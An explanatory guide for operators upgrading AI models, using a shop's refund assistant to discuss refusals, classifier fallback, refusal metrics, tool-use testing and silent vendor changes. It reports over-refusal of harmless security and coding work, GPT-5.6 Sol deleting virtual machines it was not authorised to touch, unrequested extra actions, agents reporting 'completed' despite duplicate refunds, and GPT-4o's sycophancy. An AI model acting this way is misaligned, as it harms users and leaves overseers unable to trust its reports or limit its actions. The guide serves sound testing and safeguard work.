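All three can become stricter because a new model is more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Anthropic gave Opus 5 cybersecurity safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A probe checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it.

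A company that stages attacks on its clients' networks, with their permission, would find Opus 5 more capable than Opus 4.8 but more likely to block its requests. It can apply to Anthropic for an exemption. Programmers who look for flaws in source code don't need one, because Anthropic considers that work mainly defensive and allows it on Opus 5.

### How often Fable 5's safeguards intervene

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions, averages all kinds of use, so it is a poor guide for any one operator. Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions, so a medical information service would probably have seen a much higher rate, and the kitchenware shop a much lower one.

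Independent testers ran into the safeguards too. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards diverted to it. The overall pass rate was 22.0%. If that is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

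Security researchers complained that the model rejected harmless requests. SC Media quotes IBM's Valentina Palmiotti, who said it refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". These anecdotes can't show how often this happens, but they are consistent with Anthropic's account. Anthropic classes debugging and secure coding as benign, and says it blocks some benign requests as a "safety margin" to avoid missing dangerous ones.

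Anthropic has changed what Fable 5 blocks without changing the model's name. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards in June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. An operator that tested Fable 5 at launch would have had outdated results within two months.

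Fable 5.1 triggers fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, according to Anthropic, but its safeguards are still more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5.

### Refusals that look like successes

When a classifier blocks a request to a Claude model, the API returns code 200, which normally means success, so a monitor that counts error codes records nothing unusual. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the only sign of the block is a field giving "refusal" as the reason the reply stopped. If the block comes before any output, the reply is empty. In the refund assistant, the shop's code would then find neither a tool call nor any text, and the customer would get no answer.

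The shop should therefore check the stop reason of every reply and count refusals by category. Anthropic names five: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. A refusal can also have no category. If a refusal arrives partway through a reply, the shop should discard the unfinished text.

The category for extracting reasoning could affect even a kitchenware shop if its refund tool has a field called "reasoning", which the model fills in to show staff why it approved each payment. Anthropic lists a field like this as a common cause of refusals. It doesn't recommend another model for these requests, and it charges for them even when the reply is empty. The shop could ask for a short explanation of the decision instead.

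Resending a blocked request to the same model doesn't help either, because the blocked message is still in the conversation and triggers the classifier again (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*).

### When another model takes over

In the launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 would automatically handle requests that the classifiers caught. On the API, this happens only if operators opt in.

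| Where the request comes from | What happens after a block |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps, with Fable 5 | Another Claude model answers and the user is told |
| Claude API, or the Google Cloud version that Anthropic manages | Another model answers if the request includes the fallback setting, which is still in beta |
| Other cloud platforms, or any request to Claude Haiku 5.5 | The operator's software has to resend the request, and Anthropic supplies code for this |

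Fallback can't be turned on for a whole account, so each of the three requests the refund assistant sends per complaint has to include the setting. Bricken and colleagues warn that requests sent by a retry button or after a tool call often leave it out.

An operator that uses fallback runs two models. After a conversation falls back, Anthropic normally sends its later requests straight to the second model for about an hour. If a customer's first message triggers the classifier, the second model may handle the whole refund. The shop should therefore test its prompt and tools on both models, record which one answered, and track the second model's retirement date.

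Operators can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose. Letting Anthropic choose takes less work, but the company can then change the model, as it did when it replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 for biology questions in Fable 5. An operator that names its own models can limit the list to those it has tested. In either case, if the fallback model is overloaded or the operator has reached its usage limit, the customer still gets the refusal.

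### GPT-6 Astra's limits on security work

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra because the model can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reserved the model's advanced security functions for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later (*Path to Astra*, 2026). At launch, other users could do defensive tasks such as secure code review but could not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

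The limits also affect people trying to protect their own systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. Fortune (2026) gives the example of someone who asks Astra to find and patch a vulnerability and is mistaken for an attacker. Individuals can apply for trusted access, but OpenAI requires a paid plan, extra account security and a hardware security key.

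In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is good evidence that Astra is harder to misuse than Sol. But a model should refuse all of these requests, so the figures don't show how often Astra refuses legitimate ones.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. It warns that this may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks that seem unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task ends.

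If this happened in the refund assistant after the payment but before the apology, the customer would have the money and no reply. The shop's code should check whether it has already paid the refund before retrying.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, which markets the model to businesses, promises that companies can use it "from day one, without extensive preparation or engineering work". It mentions automated checks that block harmful responses, but not that these checks can also interrupt legitimate work.

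### Comparing versions in system cards

Vendors publish safety test results in a document called a system card. A useful comparison covers both harmful requests that the model should decline and harmless ones that it should answer. The table shows Anthropic's results for prompts in seven languages. The API tests ran without a system prompt, while the app tests used the system prompt from Anthropic's chat app.

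| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmful requests handled safely, app | Harmless requests refused, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 98.79% | 0.55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 98.51% | 0.49% |

Opus 5 refused about a quarter as many harmless requests as Opus 4.8 in the API tests, but it gave unsafe answers to 3.66% of harmful requests, compared with 2.54% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic traced the increase mainly to questions about illegal drugs and disordered eating, where the model sometimes gave too much practical detail. The increase therefore matters more for a diet app than for a kitchenware shop.

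The instructions in the prompt also affect what a model refuses. Opus 5 handled more of the harmful requests safely with the chat app's instructions, but it refused about five times as many harmless ones. The shop's two pages of policy could also change what the model refuses, so the shop should test refusals with its own prompt.

Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers, which is why Fable 5 has the lowest rate of unnecessary refusals in the table even though its users complained so much about blocked requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones, but OpenAI measured this without the safeguards around the model. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said it expected those safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

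A model's safety score can fall even when the model has not become less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies to difficult prompts that followed the company's content rules. For hateful content, the share fell from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that the score reflected requests to translate hateful text, and its rules allow such translations.

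The shop could make the same scoring mistake. If a customer sends an abusive complaint in Polish and the assistant translates it accurately for staff, an automatic check for abusive language would count the translation as a failure. An operator that saw only the lower score might reject a model that had become more useful for translation.

The same table shows a fall from 100% to 92.5% for extremism. OpenAI does not attribute that fall to translations, and says only that most of the declines are not statistically significant. The measure also does not count unnecessary refusals, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

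### Testing refusals on the shop's own traffic

System cards cannot show how a model will treat the shop's customers. Refusal behaviour can also change a lot between versions, as it did when GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions directly in 2023. The shop needs its own test, with prompts in three groups:

- **Allowed.** The assistant should answer these, even if they contain alarming words. Examples are the question about cutting through bone and a complaint that a knife snapped and cut someone.
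- **Forbidden.** The assistant should decline these, such as a request for another customer's address or for a refund to a stranger's card.
- **Borderline.** The right answer depends on the details. If a customer asks about cleaning a kettle with descaler and bleach, the assistant should warn that the mixture can release toxic gas. A flat refusal would leave the customer without the warning.

Real messages with personal details removed are best for the allowed group. Forbidden requests may be rare, so staff will probably have to write some. For the borderline group, they should agree on what a good answer contains before they see any results.

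The shop should score allowed and forbidden prompts separately. Suppose it tests 900 allowed prompts and 100 forbidden ones. The old model refuses 18 of the allowed prompts and answers 2 of the forbidden ones. The new model refuses 5 and answers 15. Both models make 20 mistakes and score 98%, but the new one is more than seven times as likely to answer a forbidden prompt.

The shop should run the test through the same API and cloud platform as the live product, because the classifiers and fallback options may differ elsewhere. It should run the test once with fallback off, to see how often the new model's classifiers intervene, and once with fallback on, to see what customers would receive. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, supports both settings for Claude models and records the details of each refusal. Staff should also read the refused prompts, since a single word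 in the shop's instructions may be causing many of the refusals.

### How many prompts the test needs

Unnecessary refusals are usually rare, so a small test can easily miss an increase. Suppose the old model refuses 2% of allowed prompts and the shop wants to know if the new one refuses 4%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of prompts per model:

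n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The next bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance, and the last one is the size of the increase. With 1,140 prompts, the shop would expect about 23 refusals from the old model and 46 from the new one. With 200, it would expect 4 and 8, and have roughly a one in five chance of detecting the difference.

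Smaller changes in the refusal rate take many more prompts to detect. A rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 prompts per model, while a rise from 2% to 6% takes about 370.

The prompts have to be independent, so the shop cannot run 114 prompts ten times each. A model that refuses a prompt once is likely to refuse it again, so the repeats would add little information about other prompts. Near-copies of one customer's question cause the same problem.

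Sending the same prompts to both models can reduce the number needed. In the best case, the new model refuses every prompt the old one refused, plus an equal number of others. The shop could then detect the increase with about 390 prompts by counting only those that one model refuses and the other answers. It can't know in advance how much the refusals will overlap, so planning for 1,140 prompts is safer. At the earlier rates of 7 and 10.75 cents per complaint, running that many on both models would cost about $200.

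## Checking how the new model uses tools

If the refund assistant words an apology badly, the customer reads one awkward message, but refunding the kettle twice costs the shop $45 and leaves its records wrong. The monthly accounts include both refunds, and when the customer next writes in, the model looks up the order and finds two returned kettles.

Whether a mistake can be undone depends partly on the system the model is working in. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports 9,468 trials in which AI agents (models that work through a task by calling tools) used nine kinds of database. In one task, agents were instructed to remove every table not on a list, and the list left out the backup. The agents permanently lost planted test records in 81–83% of trials on PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite. They lost none on Cassandra and ClickHouse, where the deletion could be undone.

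A week after GPT-5.6 launched, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that the model had unexpectedly deleted files. This mostly happened when users gave it full access to their computer without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what the model can affect. The model tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home folder, but deleted the folder by mistake. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, two developers had complained publicly about files they could not recover, and OpenAI was adding safeguards.

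### Toloka's test of 711 business workflows

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (July 2026) compares tool use before and after an upgrade in unusual detail. Toloka, which evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.5 and two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and the cheaper Terra, on 711 tasks from six areas: airlines, travel, logistics, manufacturing, fast-food restaurants and human resources at a bank. Each model had to read records and company policy, deal with a user played by another AI model, and change the right records. The tasks, policies, tools and visible settings were the same for every model, so the test was close to an upgrade in which an operator changes only the model's name.

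Experts specified the exact state the database should be in at the end of each task. A run passed only if the final database matched, whatever the model told the user. Each model attempted every task five times, and Toloka gave the six areas equal weight in the average.

| Reasoning level | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 65.7% | 62.0% (−3.7 points) | 57.0% (−8.7 points) |
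| Extra high | 66.2% | 62.2% (−4.0 points) | 59.5% (−6.7 points) |

On 10,000 similar workflows, Sol's fall at medium reasoning would mean about 370 more failures, net. The 95% confidence interval is 1.8 to 5.7 points, or 180 to 570 more failures. If tasks are weighted equally, rather than areas, the fall is 4.4 points, or 440 more failures.

Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on seven of the eight public agent tests that Toloka compared. The exception was the telecom part of τ²-bench, the customer-service test, where the score fell from 93.9% to 85.1%. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports gains for Sol on two tests of tool use, from 12.9% to 18.1% on AutomationBench and from 55.6% to 58% on Toolathlon. It also quotes Lovable, which makes app-building software, as saying it needed 35–48% fewer tool calls than with the prior model.

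Both sets of results can be right. Toloka suggests that coding tests often reward a working solution even if the model took a long route to it, whereas office workflows also require the model to change nothing else and to stop when the task is done. Public rankings are also too coarse to show a four-point fall. Across seventeen other models, Toloka's scores broadly agreed with a public index of agent ability, but typically differed from the trend by about nine points.

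### Extra actions, wrong values and fewer rejected calls

Toloka also counted what the models did before reaching the final state. The ranges for GPT-5.6 cover both models and both reasoning levels. Each percentage is a share of the runs in which the behaviour could have occurred.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an identical tool call | 19% | 24–30% |
| Read records after a change, then made another change | 25% | 34–39% |
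| Left extra records in the database | 7% | 10–12% |
| Made a tool call that failed | 21% | 7–10% |
| Checked the record after its last change | 3% | 7–10% |

Reversals, in which the model changed a value and later tried to restore one it had written earlier, rose by 1.8 to 3.8 points.

The improvements in the last two rows are narrow. Nearly all of the drop in failed calls came from the airline tasks, where GPT-5.5 often filled in a ticketing tool's fields incorrectly. Most of Sol's additional checking was in logistics. Even with GPT-5.6, about nine in ten final changes went unchecked.

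The losses were largest on tasks that other models completed 67–80% of the time. On the hardest tasks, Sol at medium reasoning did about as well as GPT-5.5. An operator that tests only the cases its old model often failed could therefore miss these losses.

To see what had gone wrong, Toloka had an AI reviewer read every case in which one model passed at least four of five runs and the other passed at most one. GPT-5.6 did worse in 123 of these cases and better in 30. If the models were equally good, chance would make these two counts about equal, so chance probably explains no more than about 30 of the 123.

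The reviewer read each case twice and sometimes classified it differently, which is why some of the counts are ranges.

| Main problem in the 123 cases | Cases |
|---|---|
| Duplicate or unnecessary action | 39–43 |
| Right record, wrong value | 30–31 |
| Found the relevant rule but misapplied it | 23–28 |
| Left out a step or stopped early | 16–17 |
| Reasonable reading of an ambiguous task | 4 |
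| Failed to find the information | 3–4 |

Toloka attributes about two-thirds of the cases to the first two problems, but its own counts give 56–60%.

In one travel cancellation, the correct refund was $662 because a $35 fee was non-refundable. The model calculated this correctly but refunded $697. In an airline task, GPT-5.6 updated a customer's contact details correctly but then opened an extra ticket that required no action. It could also do too little. When a warehouse worker reported missing pay but could not remember the date of the shift, GPT-5.5 submitted the correction, as the policy allowed. GPT-5.6 asked for the date and closed the ticket without submitting anything.

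GPT-5.6 won most of its 30 cases by applying a policy correctly, finishing incomplete work or entering the right value. In one case, it refused an "executive override" that GPT-5.5 had accepted against the rules.

Raising the reasoning level did not solve the problem. Moving Sol from medium to extra high added 1,088 reasoning tokens per run, which cost about 3.3 cents at its launch price, and changed its success rate by only 0.2 points. Terra's success rate rose by 2.5 points. Both models left more extra records at the higher level.

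### How far to trust the result

Toloka has a commercial interest in this finding. It runs a private testing platform for AI developers and for businesses that use their models, so it benefits if customers conclude that public tests are not enough. It keeps the tasks secret to prevent developers from training on them, so outsiders cannot rerun the study, but it has published the results of individual runs and the code for its statistics.

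A more serious problem is that Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May but GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI could have changed the systems around its models in between, and Toloka acknowledges that it cannot rule this out.

The study also compares this upgrade with eleven others, each within one vendor's model family, from seven vendors in all. All eleven raised the average score on the same 711 tasks, including the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which gained 3.0 points. The tasks are therefore unlikely to simply penalise newer models, and a fall in the average seems to be unusual.

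Exact matching can fail a run because of a harmless difference. Toloka found five tasks with suspect grading, including one where the grade depended on the order of two notifications, but excluding all five tasks changed the results by no more than 0.2 points. The reviewer raised some doubt about the wording or grading in 71 of the 153 cases it read.

The evidence is weaker for other kinds of business. Six areas are too few to show that the fall would occur elsewhere, and Sol improved in manufacturing. When Toloka treated each area as a single result, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance ranged from 3% to 19% across the four comparisons.

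The study tested GPT-5.6 with the same policies and tools as GPT-5.5, which is the right test of a drop-in replacement. This test does not show how well GPT-5.6 would perform if an operator adapted the prompt for it.

### OpenAI's evidence on unrequested actions

OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the study, but the company's own test results are consistent with its findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Sol goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

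OpenAI found this by replaying its employees' coding sessions. It had both models continue each session from its beginning, and used another AI model to simulate the tools' replies so that the models' actions could not affect real systems. When a judge had to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

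In one example from internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and deleted files. It later admitted that some unsaved work might be lost.

These results come from coding at OpenAI, often at the highest reasoning levels, so they cannot confirm the size of the fall that Toloka measured. They do make it more plausible that the extra actions come from the model itself. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the cause, and has seen stronger effects when the prompt emphasises persistence. In the launch post, a customer praises Sol for its persistence. An operator whose prompt includes a line such as "keep going until the problem is solved" should test Sol with and without that line.

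Independent evidence on GPT-5.6 is limited. The testing company Artificial Analysis also found a drop in performance on customer-service work, using τ²-bench. Xu and Wu found that Sol followed instructions less strictly than GPT-5.5, but nearly all of the difference was in formatting.

The problem may have shrunk since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised and potentially destructive actions in simulated browsing and office work.

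### Delegation and self-checking in Claude Opus 5

Opus 5 delegates work more readily than earlier models. It delegates to subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each handle part of a task. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says subagents are worthwhile for large pieces of independent work, such as searching many files at once, but add cost and delay to small ones. If the shop's software allowed subagents, the assistant might use them for tasks as small as looking up a kettle and checking the refund.

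Operators can tell the model in the prompt when to delegate, or use software to limit the number of subagents and total spending. A software limit is more reliable because it does not depend on how the model interprets the prompt. Older versions of Claude Code lack these limits, so Anthropic advises updating Claude Code before switching to Opus 5.

Because Opus 5 checks its own work, Anthropic recommends that operators remove old double-checking instructions and any separate checking steps they added for earlier models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company also removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

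The shop can try deleting the instruction "check the amount again before you reply" and compare the results, but it should keep the code that checks the amount before paying. That code costs almost nothing to run and works the same way with every model.

Opus 5 can also add steps nobody requested, much as GPT-5.6 did in Toloka's tests. For narrow tasks, Anthropic suggests telling the model to deliver what was asked, at the intended scope, and to do nothing clearly beyond it. Operators have to measure for themselves how well this instruction works.

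### Forced tool use and skipped searches in Claude Fable 5.1

With Fable 5, the shop could use a setting to force the model to call the order lookup first. Fable 5.1 rejects any request that forces a tool call, although Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the move from Fable 5 as "mostly drop-in".

Anthropic recommends naming the required tool in the instructions and turning on strict checking of its fields. Strict checking ensures that any call has the right format, but the model can still fail to make one. The shop has therefore replaced a guarantee that the order lookup will run with an instruction to run it. Its code can restore the guarantee by refusing to pay a refund until the lookup has run. The shop should also count how often the model skips the lookup.

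Anthropic lists three other changes that cause no error:

- At low effort, Fable 5.1 answers from memory more often instead of searching. A customer who asks about returning an opened box might get a plausible general answer instead of the shop's policy.
- In long tasks, it may make tool calls one at a time when it could have made several at once, which takes longer and uses more tokens.
- It writes fewer progress messages between calls.

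Any of these could leave the final database unchanged, so the shop has to look at the tool calls as well as the records to notice them.

### Comparing final states in a sandbox

The shop can run the same kind of test on its own complaints. It needs a copy of the order database with personal details removed, a refund function that records payments without making them, and a message function that sends nothing. It should restore the same starting data before every run, or a refund from one run could affect the next.

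For each complaint, staff write down what should have changed by the end. For the cracked kettle in order 48213, that is one refund of $45 with the reason code "damaged" and one message to the customer. Everything else should stay the same. Staff should also decide which differences to ignore, such as exact times and the order of notifications, so that harmless variation does not count as failure.

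A test that checks only the requested change can miss other changes the agent made. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026) tested agents in a project-management application and recorded every row they changed. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed 47 extra rows, including labels and the people assigned to tasks. The method uses copy-on-write, so the agent reads the existing data but the system stores the agent's changes separately. Testers can then list and discard the changes without copying the whole database.

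The same study shows why the shop should read some failed runs before blaming the model. The application's tools referred to "work items", but the test prompts called them "issues", so an agent that searched for "issue" would not immediately find the right tool.

Replaying a customer's old messages works only while the new model asks the same questions as the old one. If the new model asks for a photograph and the old one didn't, the recorded reply may make no sense. The shop can have another model play the customer, using a fixed set of facts for each complaint, but this adds variation. In about a fifth of the 123 cases that got worse in Toloka's study, the simulated user behaved differently with the two models. Most of those failures recurred across the five runs, so the shop should also run each complaint several times.

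Running 200 complaints five times on each model would cost $177.50 at the earlier rates, the same as running 1,000 complaints once. The shop can start with complaints that the old model gets right at least four times and the new one at most once. If each model has a 50% chance of getting a complaint right on each run, that complaint has only a 3.5% chance of meeting this condition.

### Counting duplicates, reversals and unrequested actions

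A final-state comparison shows only whether a run passed. The shop should also count certain actions in the log of tool calls, to find out why runs fail and to catch problems in runs that end in the right state.

| What to count | Example in the refund assistant | Does the final database show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate action | Two refunds for one kettle | Yes, unless the refund function blocks the second |
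| Reversal | Reason code changed from "damaged" to "wrong item" and back | No |
| Unrequested action | An extra case opened for staff | Yes |
| Missing action | An apology that promises a refund, with no refund | Yes |
| Skipped lookup | A refund based on the price the customer gave | Not if that price was correct |

The shop should count repeated lookups separately from repeated refunds, because a repeated lookup wastes a fraction of a cent and a repeated refund costs $45. Even reversing a change can do harm if the customer gets an email each time.

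The operator should compare these counts with the old model's. If the old model opened an unnecessary case in 2 of 1,000 runs and the new one does so in 30, staff will have 28 more cases to close per thousand complaints, even if customers notice nothing.

Duplicates are especially likely when a tool call fails and the agent can't tell whether the action went through. The shop can test this by having the refund function record the payment and then return a timeout error. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studied this kind of failure in newer models. GPT-6 Sol produced duplicates in 20% of the runs with a fault and Claude Opus 5.5 in 23%. When the software library automatically retried failed calls, both figures rose to 49%. The shop needs to check the records because the agent's final report can't be relied on to reveal duplicates. In the main experiment, 90% of the runs with duplicates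 ended with the status "completed".

A safeguard that helps one model may not help another. In the same study, a method called "guard" raised the exactly-once score, which falls when an action is missing or repeated, from 59% to 76% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. For GPT-6 Sol, the score fell from 79% to 76%. The shop should therefore retest its existing safeguards with the new model.

Some limits belong in the shop's own code. The refund function can give each damaged item a unique reference and reject a second refund for the same reference, however the model behaves. Toloka also recommends ending a task with a check that a program can perform, and allowing no further changes once the check passes. In the refund assistant, the code could confirm that the refund matches the price of the broken item, then switch off every tool that changes records while the model writes its apology.

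## Detecting changes when the model's name stays the same

The refund assistant can start to behave differently even if the shop has changed nothing. A change in behaviour is silent if the model's name stays the same and the vendor gives operators no notice. The shop would probably run its migration tests only before a planned switch, so it needs a separate way to monitor the model it already uses.

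### What a fixed snapshot prevents

| What changes | Example | Does choosing a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor points an alias to another model | Google's "latest" name for Gemini Pro, March 2026 | Yes |
| The vendor updates the model in its chat app | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Yes on the API, but not in the app |
| The vendor redirects a dated name | Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, May 2025 | No |
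| A reseller sends requests to a cheaper model | Suspected on several resale platforms in 2026 | No |
| The serving software has a fault | Claude, August and September 2025 | No |
| The vendor changes a product built around the model | Claude Code, March and April 2026 | No |

The AI company ModelsLab (2026) reported that the alias moved to Gemini 3.1 Pro three days before Google shut down the older preview.

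When a vendor offers a snapshot, it promises to keep the model fixed but not the systems around it, and operators cannot inspect the vendor's servers to check that it keeps this promise. Some rerouting is disclosed, such as the option for operators to have a second model respond when the first refuses. The cases below were harder for customers to anticipate.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

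OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

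Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the updated model felt slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Users noticed quickly, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had also concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

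OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates, to list their known limitations, and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch.

The refund assistant could go wrong in the same way if the shop used an alias for a chat model. A test of refund amounts would catch the change only if the assistant started agreeing with customers so readily that it approved refunds against the shop's policy.

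### Anthropic's misrouted requests

Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 lasted much longer, partly because they affected only some requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three separate problems. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality output more often than it should have.

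Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first fault to 5 August, when it affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more short requests to machines set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

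Users began to report worse answers in early August. In its postmortem, Anthropic says it could not easily distinguish the first reports from the usual variation in feedback, and began investigating in late August as complaints became more frequent and persistent. By 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, it had identified all the causes and put fixes or workarounds in place.

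Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. It denied ever lowering quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. These accounts contain no outside evidence to contradict that, but the drop in quality affected operators the same way whether or not Anthropic intended it.

A snapshot would not have protected the shop, but its choice of platform might have. The misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which is another reason to test on the platform that serves customers.

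In spring 2026, Anthropic had a similar problem in Claude Code, while the API was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The model became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
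- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users noticed these problems before Anthropic's own tests could reproduce them. A company whose programmers used Claude Code would also have missed the problems if it had tested the same model only through the API.

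### Google's redirection of a dated Gemini name

A date in a model's name does not guarantee that the model will stay the same. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 05-06. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), Google's Logan Kilpatrick confirmed that the earlier version, 03-25, "now points to the most recent version", so developers who kept using the old name got the new model. He told them that "no action is required to use the improved model".

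Google disclosed the redirection in the post, but developers had no time to test the new version first. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one developer reported that the company's internal tests were now failing in many cases. Others complained of slower replies and worse handling of long documents. Satisfied developers rarely join such a discussion, so it cannot show how common these problems were. In another forum thread, a developer called the new version "nothing short of stunning" for creating and editing artifacts.

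One developer checked whether the redirection also applied on Vertex AI. With the temperature at zero and a fixed seed (a number that makes random choices as repeatable as possible), requests to the two dated names returned different text, token counts and probabilities. This was good evidence that Vertex AI was still running the March version, so developers could move their products there for a time.

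The developers complained repeatedly that Google had not replied in the discussion. A month later, Google released a third version, and Kilpatrick said it closed the gap on "03-25 regressions", according to *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*. This suggests at least some of the complaints about the model were justified. Google later redirected the 05-06 name as well, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*.

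### Comparing today's replies with a stored baseline

The easiest check is to record the model name returned with each reply. In May 2025, developers used the `modelVersion` field in Gemini's replies to see which version had answered. A sample reply from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contains the full name of a snapshot, `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. The shop can set an alert for any change in this field. But the field would not reveal a serving fault, and a dishonest reseller could put any name in it.

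To detect other changes, the shop has to compare the model's behaviour now with its behaviour earlier:

1. Choose a few fixed test messages, called probes, and keep the prompt, tools and settings the same every time.
2. Soon after accepting the model, run each probe about 50 times and store the replies as a baseline. Spread the runs over several days, so that the baseline includes ordinary variation between servers.
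3. Run each probe a few times a day.
4. Use a two-sample test to find out how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the new replies and the baseline.
5. If the difference is too large to be plausible as chance, repeat the test on fresh replies before acting.

Suppose one probe is a complaint that a lid does not fit its saucepan. The lid could be damaged, or the shop could have sent the wrong one. In 50 baseline runs, the model gave the reason code "damaged" 30 times and "wrong item" 20 times. In today's 10 runs, it gave "wrong item" every time.

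The shop can use the same shuffling method as Xu and Wu, here with random groups of 50 and 10. A difference as large as the real one appears in only about 1 in 1,250 shuffles, so the model has very probably changed.

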